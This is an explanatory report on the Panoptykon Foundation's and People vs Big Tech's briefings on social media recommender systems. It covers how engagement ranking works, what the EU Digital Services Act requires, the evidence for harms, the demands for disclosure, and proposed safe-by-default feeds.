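# Panoptykon Foundation's proposals for fixing recommender systems and making social media feeds safe by default

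## What are Panoptykon's papers on feeds, and which EU rules do they build on?

The Panoptykon Foundation is a Polish digital rights organisation. A group of lawyers founded it in April 2009 to oppose surveillance, and it still focuses mainly on what public authorities and companies do with people's data. The Sigrid Rausing Trust, a funder, says in its profile *Panoptykon Foundation* that the organisation monitors laws, intervenes in legal disputes and teaches digital security.

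Panoptykon's work on social media concerns recommender systems, the algorithms that select, rank and filter what users see on platforms such as Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. AFP's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) explains that these algorithms pick posts by predicting which ones each user will click, watch, react to, comment on or share. This method is usually called engagement-based ranking. Between August 2023 and March 2024, Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech, a campaign network, published three briefings on it. The two groups argue that ranking by engagement harms users and public debate, and that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation on the duties of online platforms, obliges the largest platforms to reduce that harm.

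### The task force and its partners

Katarzyna Szymielewicz, Panoptykon's co-founder and president, was working on feeds well before the briefings. In 2019 she published a manifesto on giving users back control of their data, as she recounts in *Reclaiming the Algorithm* (February 2026). In 2021, while the EU was negotiating the DSA, Panoptykon fought for an amendment that would have made the largest platforms accept ranking algorithms from outside providers, but the final law does not include this requirement.

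In 2022 Szymielewicz proposed a Recommender Systems Task Force. In *Grantee Spotlight*, a piece for the funder Civitates, she describes it as an informal platform where groups could coordinate projects and share what they were hearing in Brussels. She admits that it was hard at first to turn the idea into results. That changed in 2023, when the group's research and campaign gave it some leverage in talks with the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms.

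People vs Big Tech, an open network of civil society organisations and individuals, broadened support for the work. The network includes more than 100 organisations, according to Foxglove's *Tanya O'Carroll, Senior Fellow*. Tanya O'Carroll, who coordinates it, co-founded and directed Amnesty International's technology programme and has sued Facebook over its surveillance advertising.

Szymielewicz drafted the first briefing with Dorota Głowacka of Panoptykon, and the last one herself. She signed the first as senior adviser to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, not as Panoptykon's president. O'Carroll contributed to both, as did Marc Faddoul of AI Forensics, a group that investigates platform algorithms. Alexander Hohlfeld, an independent researcher, and Bhargav Srinivasa Desikan of the University of Chicago worked on the first, and Oliver Marsh of AlgorithmWatch gave input to the last.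 The acknowledgements list many more people, including some from Amnesty, Mozilla and the German anti-hate group HateAid. Most of these contributors work for organisations that campaign on platform power, and the briefings are advocacy documents with a fair amount of technical detail.

### Three briefings in seven months

Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech's *Fixing Recommender Systems* came out on 25 August 2023, the day the DSA's strictest rules began to apply to nineteen very large platforms and search engines. Those companies had to give the Commission their first assessments of the risks they pose, but the Commission had issued no official guidelines on scope or format, so each company could choose its own metrics. Szymielewicz and Głowacka wrote for the officials who would have to read the results. They set out six claims about how feeds cause harm, which they call hypotheses, each with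 questions for the companies. They also listed technical information that platforms should disclose. They say researchers have had too little data to establish which design feature causes which harm, and they hoped the new assessments and audits would supply it.

Later in 2023, the group moved from describing problems to designing solutions. People vs Big Tech's *Prototyping User Empowerment* proposes nine changes to the interface, including better ways to give feedback on a post and controls over the signals that shape a feed. It recommends that platforms test these ideas openly on real users and revise them, and that the Commission use its powers to make sure they do.

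However, a control helps only the people who find and use it. The last briefing, People vs Big Tech's *Safe by Default* (7 March 2024), covers what everyone else sees. It lists five categories of change to platforms' default settings, beginning with a feed that does not track behaviour. It still calls for what it terms authentic personalisation, a feed that users tailor by deliberate choice, but safe defaults must come first.

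The date was partly political, as elections to the European Parliament were due that June. People vs Big Tech's *Civil Society Groups Demand Social Media Platforms Go "Safe By Default"* (2024) announced the briefing together with an open letter from over a dozen organisations to the Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT. In that press release, O'Carroll calls a switch to feeds without profiling "an immediate fix". The briefing, however, warns that no "one quick switch" will make a platform safe, that any experiment with recommender systems could cause new harms, and that platforms should test and refine the measures before introducing them. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since turning off profiling could be a first step, but the proposals should be judged by the briefing's version.

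### How a platform ranks a feed

A modern recommender system is a chain of algorithms. One gathers a pool of candidate posts, because a platform cannot assess every post each time somebody opens the app. Another scores the candidates. Others filter out posts that the platform considers harmful and add some variety. The user sees the remaining posts in order of score. The sequence differs between companies, and filters can run at several points.

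A current example is X, formerly Twitter, which published its feed code on 20 January 2026, according to the marketing trade outlet PPC Land. In the notes to a later version, xAI, the company behind the AI model Grok, explains that the "For You" feed draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a global pool of posts by everyone else. A model derived from Grok then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each post in various ways, and the post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions.

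Weighted sums of this sort are common. Cooper and Chapman, in *Making Recommender Systems Work for People*, describe the usual method: the platform gives each action a weight, predicts how likely the user is to take that action, and adds up the products. (Some platforms have a neural network produce the ranking score instead.) As a formula:

score = sum of (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

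Suppose a platform counts only two actions, a like with a weight of 1 and an emoji reaction with a weight of 5. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of an emoji reaction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 10% | 1% | (1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.15 |
| Post B | 4% | 4% | (1 × 0.04) + (5 × 0.04) = 0.24 |

Post B ranks first. But if the platform showed each post to 100 such users, it would expect eleven responses to post A and eight to post B. With equal weights, post A would rank first, with a score of 0.11 against 0.08. Post B, which provokes more reactions, ranks first only when a reaction counts for more than two likes. The company chooses that weight, so it can change the order even if the posts and users stay the same.

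According to Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech, Facebook at one time counted an emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. A formula like this doesn't account for why somebody reacts, so anger and delight add the same amount to the score unless the company gives them separate weights.

The probabilities come mostly from the user's past behaviour. Platforms record clicks, shares, the time spent on a video and the length of each visit, and infer from them what will hold that person's attention, a practice called behavioural profiling. Explicit signals are what users deliberately tell the platform, for instance by declaring an interest or clicking "show me less". The proposals rely heavily on the distinction between explicit and implicit signals, but it is not always clear. The glossary to *Fixing Recommender Systems* lists liking a post as an example of explicit feedback and "likes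 and shares" as an example of implicit feedback.

Companies have an obvious reason to rank this way. More use means a larger audience for advertisers, as Cooper and Chapman point out.

### What the DSA requires

The DSA places lighter duties on online platforms in general, with exemptions for small firms, and heavier duties on very large online platforms (VLOPs). A VLOP is a platform that has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and that the Commission has designated as one. Of the articles the briefings rely on, Articles 25 and 27 apply to online platforms in general, and the rest apply only to the largest services. The details below follow the final text from the Council of the EU (2022).

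Article 25 forbids platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It most clearly applies to misleading buttons and endless pop-ups. Szymielewicz argues that a ranking system also comes close to manipulation when it treats impulsive clicks as real preferences. This is an argument about how the law could develop, and one obstacle is that the ban excludes practices that EU consumer law or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already covers.

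Under Article 27, platforms must explain in plain language the "main parameters" of their recommender systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. They must also list any options users have for changing these parameters. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them easily from the feed itself. It is unclear how much detail is enough, and Cooper and Chapman note that the first round of audits found platforms interpreting the requirement in different ways.

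Articles 34 and 35 are the core of the briefings' legal case. Once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, a VLOP must assess the systemic risks that stem from its service. Article 34 lists four kinds:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and non-discrimination;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
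- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious harm to a person's physical or mental well-being.

The company has to consider how the design of its recommender system influences each of these risks. Article 35 then requires it to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it has found. Adapting the recommender system is one of the listed measures, but the list opens with "may include", so the company gets the first choice of remedy. After a public consultation, the Commission can publish guidelines that recommend particular measures.

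Two further articles let outsiders check the company's claims. Article 37 requires each VLOP to pay for an independent audit every year. If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the company has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. Article 40 gives regulators access to the data they need to check compliance. It also lets vetted researchers examine internal data relevant to systemic risks, and requires platforms to share publicly available data with researchers in real time.

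### The gap in Article 38

Article 38 requires every VLOP to provide, for each of its recommender systems, at least one option that does not rely on profiling. It does not require this option to be the default, so a company can comply while starting every new user on the profiled feed and keeping them there unless they look for the alternative.

Maximilian Gahntz and Claire Pershan, who later contributed to the briefings, criticised Article 38 before it took effect. In *Action Recommended* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), they objected that it only lets users choose between feeds with and without profiling, when users need finer control over which data shape their recommendations. They also expected platforms to hide the profiling-free option for commercial reasons, and wanted regulators to use Article 25 against this.

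Three years later Szymielewicz reports that all VLOPs have built alternative feeds, but none makes them the default. Few people choose them, and many who try them return to the default feed. She blames the quality of the alternatives, which are usually either a chronological list or a selection of trending content. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, the research centre where Cooper and Chapman work, adds that a poor alternative lets platforms claim that users prefer ranking by engagement. That inference would be weak, because people who reject a poor alternative might still choose a good one.

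A second weakness of Article 38 is that it restricts the use of personal data but not the goal of the ranking. A trending feed, which lists the posts that most people are clicking on, needs no profile of anybody and still rewards engagement. This is why the March 2024 letter asked for defaults that use neither behavioural profiling nor engagement. In another respect Article 38 is stricter than the briefings, because it uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. That definition covers automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests or behaviour, whether the platform observed the data or the user supplied them. A feed based on declared interests, which *Safe by Default* recommends, might therefore legally count as profiling.

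No article prescribes a default feed, so the briefings base their case for one on Article 35. They argue that if the standard feed creates a systemic risk, the company must reduce that risk, and that changing the default is an effective way to do it. The article's wording allows this reading, and *Prototyping User Empowerment* urges the Commission to support changes to ranking and interfaces with guidelines. But a company could still reply that a milder measure would be enough, or that its ranking does not cause the risk.

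## How do the papers say feeds cause harm, and what should platforms disclose?

*Fixing Recommender Systems* is largely an answer to the last of those replies, that ranking does not cause the harm. Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech list six ways in which they think it does:

1. Feeds amplify borderline content, which a platform allows but which comes close to breaking its rules, because people engage with it.
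2. Ranking gives extra reach to users who provoke the strongest reactions, whether approving or hostile.
3. Platforms boost, protect or suppress certain voices through their own editorial choices.
4. Personalisation exploits people's vulnerabilities and harms their health, especially that of minors.
5. Platforms build in features that encourage addictive use.
6. Systems that use personal data to decide who sees what, above all in advertising, discriminate.

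The two groups admit that outsiders had not been able to prove these hypotheses, because the available data rarely showed whether a harm came from a feed's design or from "natural patterns in human behaviour". If people click on angry posts wherever they find them, a feed full of angry posts may only reflect its users' habits. To show that ranking contributes to a harm, a study has to compare what people see with what they would have seen under a different design, and little of the 2023 evidence does this.

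### Borderline posts and provocative users

The argument about borderline content starts from a remark by Facebook's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, that wherever the company draws the line on what it allows, people engage more with a post the closer it comes to that line. A system that ranks by predicted engagement will learn this pattern and move such posts up. Platforms then leave them online because they wait until a violation is evident before acting. But Zuckerberg made the remark while proposing to penalise borderline posts so that fewer people see them. Only the companies have the figures needed to tell whether the penalty outweighs the boost.

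Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech write that platforms put "precision over accuracy" when they train classifiers, the models that flag posts for moderation, but the problem they describe is low recall. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags, and accuracy is the share of all its decisions that are right. If a platform has 10,000 posts, 100 of which break the rules, and its classifier flags 40 posts, 38 of them correctly, then precision is 95%. Accuracy is over 99%, since only 64 decisions are wrong, but recall is 38%, so 62 of the 100 rule-breaking posts stay up. A company could therefore meet a demand for high accuracy without fixing the problem.

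As evidence of amplification, the two groups cite Mozilla, the foundation behind the Firefox browser, which collected volunteers' reports of harmful YouTube videos in 2021. YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. This figure alone is weak evidence, because recommendations might account for a similar share of everything people watch. Mozilla also found that recommended videos were 40% more likely to be reported than videos people had searched for. That comparison is better evidence, but people may object less to a video simply because they chose it.

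Facebook had better data, because it could trace how people arrived at a group. In an internal presentation from 2016, reported by the Wall Street Journal in 2020, company researcher Monica Lee attributed 64% of all extremist group joins to Facebook's own recommendation tools. This is good evidence that the tools led people to the groups, but it does not show how many would have found them anyway. The figure also concerns suggested groups, not the order of posts in a feed.

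A more recent audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), compares X's ranked "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed. The researchers ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from the US election of November 2024, and every account browsed both feeds. They used the language model GPT-4o to choose what each account liked and whom it followed, based on one of 14 invented personas. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the ranked one, a relative increase of 39%. Polarising posts, which set social groups against each other, rose from 14% to about 18.5%. Almost all of the increase in toxic posts was in the feeds of left-leaning personas.

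This strengthens the hypothesis, with some reservations. The ranked feed also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the difference reflects the whole switch between feeds, not just the ranking. The accounts were new, the period was unusually political, and X has since replaced its prediction model. A toxic post is not necessarily borderline under X's rules.

The second hypothesis is that when comments and reactions raise a post's score, the people who provoke the most of them gain reach, and other users and publishers learn to imitate them. Matthew Hindman, Nathaniel Lubin and Trevor Davis, writing in The Atlantic in 2022, studied 52 million users of popular American Facebook pages and groups and found that the top 1% of accounts produced 35% of the interactions. In a separate random sample of 30,000 users, they examined the 219 who had posted at least 25 public comments.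 Of these, 68% had spread misinformation, posted spam-like content, made bigoted comments or incited violence. A small and often abusive group dominated those discussions. However, a few people do most of the talking in many places without an algorithm, and activity figures don't measure how much reach the ranking added.

The history of Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric comes closer to showing a cause, because content changed both when Facebook adopted the metric and when it retreated from it. Facebook introduced the metric in 2018, and the fivefold weight for emoji reactions was part of it. According to internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen revealed, the metric systematically rewarded divisive, shocking and misleading posts. European political parties said it had pushed them towards far more negative content, because engagement with their positive and policy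 posts had collapsed. When Facebook retreated from the metric, users received less problematic content. Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech give no figure for either effect.

### Whose posts people see, and who sees which ads

The third hypothesis is that platforms cause harm when they decide that certain people or topics are undesirable, limit their reach, and leave users no effective way to contest the decision. The clearest evidence comes from internal TikTok documents that netzpolitik.org and The Intercept published in 2019 and 2020. TikTok told moderators to mark disabled people's videos as "Risk 4", which hid them from viewers outside the country of upload. It also put overweight and LGBT+ users on a list of "special users" and stopped recommending their videos after a set number of views. The documents show that TikTok limited these users' reach intentionally, but they describe moderation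 rules at only one company, and a feed that didn't rank posts by engagement could have the same rules.

A platform's intent is harder to establish from outside. The research group Tracking Exposed found that TikTok showed users who appeared to be in Israel less Palestinian activist content and more videos related to the Israeli army. Its researchers suspected hidden suppression, but a preference for local content could explain at least part of the pattern.

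The strongest study in the briefing concerns advertising. An advertiser chooses who may see an ad, and the platform's delivery algorithm then selects which of those people see it. Muhammad Ali and colleagues (2019) bought job ads on Facebook with the same target audience, bidding strategy and timing, so that only the content differed. The audiences still differed sharply. At the extremes, men made up 90% of the people who saw ads for lumber jobs, and white users 72%. Women made up 85% of the audience for supermarket cashier jobs, and Black users 75% of the audience for jobs at taxi companies. Since the advertisers had not asked for these differences, the likely cause is the platform's own predictions of who would find an ad relevant. The result supports a causal claim about ad delivery but does not necessarily apply to ordinary posts, so the two groups ask platforms how closely the systems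 that rank ads and posts are connected.

### Vulnerable users and addictive features

What a person lingers over can reveal an eating disorder or an anxiety problem, even if the platform never labels it. The fourth hypothesis is that the feed responds with more of the same, the person keeps watching, and the system treats this as confirmation. Each video might be harmless to most people, so moderation will not catch the pattern.

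One of the studies behind this claim is a survey of 78 patients at an Italian centre for young people with eating disorders. Over 60% said TikTok had shown them content promoting eating disorders, and 59% felt more insecure after watching diet-related videos. But all of them were already ill, some had searched for such content, and the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the feed made them worse or their illness led them to the videos.

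In 2021, The Wall Street Journal tested TikTok's feed without human users by setting up more than 100 automated accounts with assigned interests. For accounts that lingered over weight loss and exercise videos, these topics soon made up more than half of the feed. This is good evidence of how the feed responds to watch time, but the test could not measure harm to people.

Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026), in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, ran a similar experiment with tighter controls. They set up 30 new TikTok accounts in the first week of January 2026 and recorded 8,727 recommended videos. Half the accounts began by searching for phrases that express distress, and the other half for help with depression. Some then lingered on mental health videos, some skipped them, and some watched every video for about the same time. Mental health content reached about 45% of the feed for accounts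 that lingered. It averaged 11–13% for those that skipped, with most of the drop on the second day. The opening search had little effect on the total share of mental health content. Accounts that searched for help and then lingered saw more supportive than harmful videos, but harmful ones kept appearing in every group.

Each condition had only five accounts, and the AI labels for harmful videos agreed only moderately with a human's, so the totals are more reliable than the harm figures. The audit confirms that what people watch shapes their feed. It also suggests that people who skip harmful videos can quickly avoid most of them, so the risk falls mainly on those who find it hard to look away.

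The briefing's most direct finding of actual harm to health comes from a coroner in Britain, who examined the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell. Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech write that he found Instagram's and Pinterest's recommendation engines ultimately led to her death. His wording in the passages they quote is more cautious. He found that algorithms had produced binges of self-harm material, some of it unrequested, and that these were "likely to have had a negative effect" on her. He also named depression alongside online content.

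The papers argue that unpredictable rewards, such as likes that arrive in bursts, combine with endless feeds and autoplay, which remove natural stopping points, to make use habitual, and that this harms sleep, attention and mood. The best evidence for habit comes from Hunt Allcott and colleagues, who found that people used social media less after they had given it up for a time or been able to set limits on their future screen time. The evidence that habitual use causes the harms is mostly correlational. A study of several hundred Dutch teenagers linked problematic use to attention problems a year later, and a review of 42 studies linked excessive use to poor sleep, but unhappy or restless teenagers may also use their phones more. The claim that Instagram deliberately holds back likes to deliver them in bursts rests on a popular-science article from 2018.

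### What the two groups want platforms to disclose

By "meaningful transparency" Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech mean enough technical detail to test these claims. They ask first for a map of the algorithmic stack, showing which algorithms gather, score, filter and diversify posts. For each of these modules, a platform should then disclose:

- the type of model and its size;
- its inputs, such as past behaviour or time of day, and how much each one counts;
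- its loss function, a measure of error that training tries to make as small as possible, and the weight of each component;
- how the company measures its performance in use;
- its training data, how often the company retrains it, and whether people label the data.

This covers the algorithms that place ads and limit borderline content, as well as those that rank ordinary posts. The loss function is especially useful because it shows what the company has trained the system to achieve, whatever the company says publicly.

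The groups also want platforms to disclose the results of past emergency measures. Before the 2020 US election, Facebook made 63 temporary changes to its feed, including demoting posts likely to contain hate speech. Szymielewicz points out that outsiders still know very little about what changed or what effect it had. Records from before, during and after such measures would be some of the best evidence available, although a company that changes dozens of things at once will struggle to tell which one worked.

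The briefing has 44 questions for platforms. It does not specify which answers would prove its claims wrong, but for several questions a test is easy to work out.

| Question to the platform | Answer that would support the hypothesis | Answer that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| What share of recommended content had your own system flagged as borderline? | A larger share than among all posts eligible for recommendation | The same share or a smaller one |
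| Do you distinguish approving from hostile engagement when you rank posts? | No, both raise the score | Yes, hostile engagement adds nothing or lowers the score |
| If you tested ways to promote less content that harms mental health, what happened? | A change in ranking cut exposure and users felt better | Exposure fell but well-being stayed the same |
| How does use change when notifications are off? | It drops sharply | It hardly changes |

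Some of these answers would still need careful interpretation. The borderline figure depends on how many borderline posts the classifier catches, since posts it misses count in neither share. People who turn off notifications may already want to use the platform less, so to measure the effect of notifications, the company would have to turn them off for a random group of users.

The question about hostile engagement matters because researchers interpret replies and quotes in opposite ways. In 2021, a group at New York University suggested that Twitter amplified conservative news outlets partly because critics piled onto conservatives' posts with replies and quotes, which the algorithm wrongly treated as a sign of interest. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, classify replies and quotes as thoughtful engagement, and likes and retweets as impulsive. Both interpretations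 must be right about some posts, and a formula that only counts replies cannot distinguish hostile replies from thoughtful ones.

### Objections to disclosure

Platforms have mainly defended disclosing so little by saying that the data may contain trade secrets and could help people manipulate the feed. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) proposes a compromise in which auditors would receive the full list of weights, while the public would learn only the quartile of each one, for instance that comments are among the most heavily weighted quarter of signals. This would hide the exact weights from competitors but do less to prevent manipulation, because a spammer who knows which quarter a signal belongs to already knows what to fake.

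The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) goes further and calls for platforms to publish all system-wide weights, but not those for individual users. An older paper, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022), avoids the problem by leaving the data inside the company. It concluded that the best methods for studying a feed's effects are the ones companies already use internally, and proposed that companies apply them to questions of public interest and release the findings. This would reveal less about the system and more about its effects, but outsiders would have to trust the company's work or have it audited.

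The final scoring formula has few weights, and the company chooses them. The technical objection that weights mean little applies to the deep neural networks that predict what a user will do, which can have millions of learned parameters that nobody can read individually. For these networks, Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech suggest Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction.

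In 2023, X, then still called Twitter, became the first major social media platform to publish its engagement formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. X's January 2026 code release appeared to omit the weights, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. X published them in August, and Li and Gao note that the weight of a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5.

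Li and Gao used the 2023 formula to rebuild the ranking system and simulate changes to it on posts from the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to reduce the exposure of posts linking to low-credibility sources, and sometimes increased it. Exposure fell when they added a rule that held a post back until the system expected it to draw enough replies and quotes. In the existing formula, a large number of expected likes can make up for a lack of replies, whatever the exact weights. If this holds on the real platform, a regulator would need the whole formula, not just the weights, to see that ordering X to adjust the weights would be the wrong remedy.

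Even so, Morosini and colleagues warn that published code does not make a system transparent. Without the trained models and live data, outsiders cannot verify that the code produces the feed people see, and many effects appear only when the system runs. They conclude that outside testing is still necessary.

### What platforms have published

The public first saw the risk assessments in November 2024, more than a year after companies began submitting them to the Commission. Nineteen services published reports, according to Liberties' *A Critical Look at the DSA's First Risk Assessments*. The most detailed early response came in March 2025 from the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, which examined the reports from Google, Meta, TikTok and X. It worked with People vs Big Tech and the Recommender Systems Task Force, so the people who had written the questions also helped evaluate the companies'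 answers.

Their main criticism was that the companies wrote about harmful content and bad actors but said little about their own design. YouTube was the exception on addiction, naming the risk that its service stimulates behavioural addictions in children and listing break reminders, bedtime reminders and switching off autoplay for supervised accounts. Neither its report nor its audit explained how these measures had been evaluated. X acknowledged that heavy use may increase the risk of depression and self-harm, but the remedy it cited was banning posts that encourage suicide or self-harm, which doesn't address heavy use. Most of the data in the reports was already public.

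X also cited a 2021 study by Twitter's researchers, which found that the ranked feed amplified the political right more than the left in six of seven countries. X presented the study as evidence that it is hard to show that a recommender system causes political bias, and offered no further research. Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech had made much the same point about causation in 2023, as a reason for companies to release more data.

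Companies also argue that the DSA does not explicitly require them to back up their claims in these reports. The Coordination Group replies that one of the law's stated aims is users' trust, which is impossible without proof. This legal argument is weak because it relies on a recital, which explains a law's purpose but does not itself create a duty.

Later risk assessments have improved little. In *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026), ECNL, a civil society organisation in The Hague, reviewed reports by Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from 2023 to 2025. It found them better structured but not meaningfully better in content. The platforms shared no information about any algorithms except those for automated moderation, so most items on the briefing's disclosure list remain undisclosed. They also ignored published research by Panoptykon and others.

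Even the moderation figures are hard to use. TikTok reports that its automated systems are over 98% accurate, yet in the first half of 2025 it restored about 1.3 million pieces of content after some 3 million complaints. Both figures can be true, since people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, and humans may have made some of those decisions. Neither figure shows how much illegal content TikTok missed, which is needed to measure recall, and ECNL found no such number in TikTok's report.

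Independent audits and researcher access were supposed to fill such gaps, but in February 2026 Szymielewicz described both as "in their infancy". Platforms can reject an auditor's recommendations. X rejected advice on protecting minors because, it said, they make up a very small proportion of its account holders. The researchers who audited X and TikTok worked without internal data. Morosini and colleagues had to disguise their accounts as human users, with artificial delays and matching internet addresses, so that X would not suspend them.

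## What would a safe default feed look like, and would it work?

Panoptykon and People vs Big Tech proposed remedies without waiting for better data. Their second briefing proposes user controls, and their more ambitious third briefing proposes new default settings.

### Nine controls and five defaults

The nine interface changes in *Prototyping User Empowerment* include feedback tools, controls over ranking signals and features that protect users' wellbeing. People vs Big Tech calls the changes "design provocations" and hopes they will prompt research into what users need. Design goals can conflict. For example, a screen full of controls offers more choice but makes each control harder to find. People vs Big Tech therefore wants platforms to consult civil society groups, designers and a diverse range of users.

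In *Safe by Default*, People vs Big Tech and Panoptykon ask platforms to make five kinds of change:

1. Turn behavioural profiling off by default. The platform would use only interests that people declare for this purpose and their explicit feedback on posts.
2. Rank for values other than engagement. A post would rise if users gave it positive feedback, if people who differ from one another approved of it, or if its source was credible and transparent. Credibility would matter most on sensitive topics.
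3. Prompt conscious choices. Sliders would let users ask for more long-form or more local posts, a "hard stop" button would remove a whole category, and a reset button would let them start afresh. Platforms could also let independent services rank the feed.
4. Add friction. Platforms would ask people to think before they share, limit resharing, and nudge them to log off or decide what they want from a session.
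5. Remove addictive features. Infinite scroll and autoplay would go, notifications would start switched off, and a "do not show content like this" button would have to do what it promises.

The first two changes determine which posts people see, while the other three mostly affect how they use the app. Frischmann and Benesch, who write about friction as a tool of regulation, give examples such as a delay before a post goes out, a notice that encourages deliberation, and a question that checks whether users understand what a click will do.

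### Ranking the two posts again

In the opening example, post B scored higher than post A on predicted engagement because emoji reactions counted five times as much as likes. Suppose both posts are about housing, which the user has declared as an interest. Post A explains a new rent law, and post B attacks the party that opposed it.

A simple version of the first change gives a post one point for matching a declared interest. It adds a point if the user has clicked "show me more" on similar posts and subtracts one for "show me less". This user has asked for fewer posts like post B.

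Bridging-based ranking, part of the second change, favours posts that people who usually disagree both approve of. One way to calculate it is to take the lower of two opposed groups' approval rates. In an invented example, 50% of one party's supporters and 40% of the other's approve of post A, while 90% and 10% approve of post B. Post A would rank higher because it scores 40% and post B scores 10%.

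| Ranking rule | Post A | Post B | Ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted engagement | 0.15 | 0.24 | B |
| Declared interest and explicit feedback | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | A |
| The same rule, for a user who asked for more posts like B | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 | B |
| Bridging: the lower approval rate | 40% | 10% | A |

Post B loses its lead when the feed uses the user's complaint instead of predicted reactions to rank posts. It also loses under the bridging rule, because one side's enthusiasm can't make up for the other side's rejection. Averaging the two sides would have put it first, by 50% to 45%. But if a partisan wants posts like B, a feed that follows explicit feedback will show them, while a bridging score will still favour post A. A platform using both signals would have to decide how much weight to give each.

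### Does the proposed default avoid profiling?

A chronological feed reflects a user's interests only through the accounts they follow. The proposed default also uses interests the user declares, which should make it more relevant but may count as profiling under Article 4(4) of the GDPR. A platform could argue that it is only following an instruction when it shows housing posts to somebody who ticked "housing". That argument is harder to make once the platform uses "show me less" clicks to predict which other posts that person will dislike.

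Bridging makes the problem worse. To know that opposed groups approve of a post, the platform has to know who belongs to which group, which it would usually infer from people's behavior. Political opinions are also among the data the GDPR protects most strictly. A platform could avoid this by having a language model score the text of a post instead of sorting readers into groups, but the score would only be a guess about what readers would approve of.

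Szymielewicz makes the narrower claim that authentic personalisation can work without tracking and profiling users' behaviour. This rules out observing behaviour but not every kind of profiling. The proposal goes further than Article 38 by changing the default and the goal of ranking, but Article 38 requires an option with no profiling at all. A very large platform that adopted the proposal might therefore still have to offer a second feed with no personalisation.

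### What chronological feeds do

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known test of switching off a ranking algorithm. For three months during the 2020 US election, the researchers randomly gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed and left others on the default. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and, according to Fortune (2023), more time on TikTok, YouTube and other sites instead. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, though on Facebook they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends. Their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

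However, the comparison feed was unusual because Facebook was making its 63 emergency changes at the time. Guess and colleagues found that the ranked feed had a 40.9% lower share of untrustworthy content than the chronological one. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used a separate Facebook dataset and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the experiment. The two teams define "untrustworthy" differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. But Facebook's ordinary feed probably compared less well with a chronological one than the experiment suggests.

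A later experiment on X helps explain why switching an algorithm off can seem to do little. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, followed 4,965 American users for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed and the rest the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it.

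Among people who had been on the chronological feed, those who moved to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Moving from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect, probably because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts kept appearing after the switch. Neither move affected how people felt about the opposing party (affective polarisation). However, the two groups had chosen their original feeds, so unmeasured differences between them could explain part of the result.

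If the mechanism is right, a safer default would do more for new users than for existing ones. A reset button would also have to do more than erase a behavioural profile, because the old algorithm influenced which accounts a person follows. Still, both experiments compared a ranked feed with a chronological one, so they provide little evidence about a feed built on declared interests.

### Ranking by stated preference

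Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test of explicit signals, reported in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feeds of 806 Twitter users, and the ten latest tweets from the accounts each user followed. They asked the users about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

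The tweets in the ranked feed were angrier, more partisan and more hostile to the other side. Users valued them slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary) but valued the political ones less (by 0.18). This supports Panoptykon's claim that engagement is a poor guide to what people want, at least in politics.

The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by their answers, scoring a yes as 1, indifference as 0 and a no as −1. The ten highest-scoring tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards the user's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, as with the user in the table who asks for more of post B. The researchers got a better result when they broke ties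 in favour of tweets without such hostility, which suggests that explicit feedback works better when combined with some measure of a post's effect on public debate.

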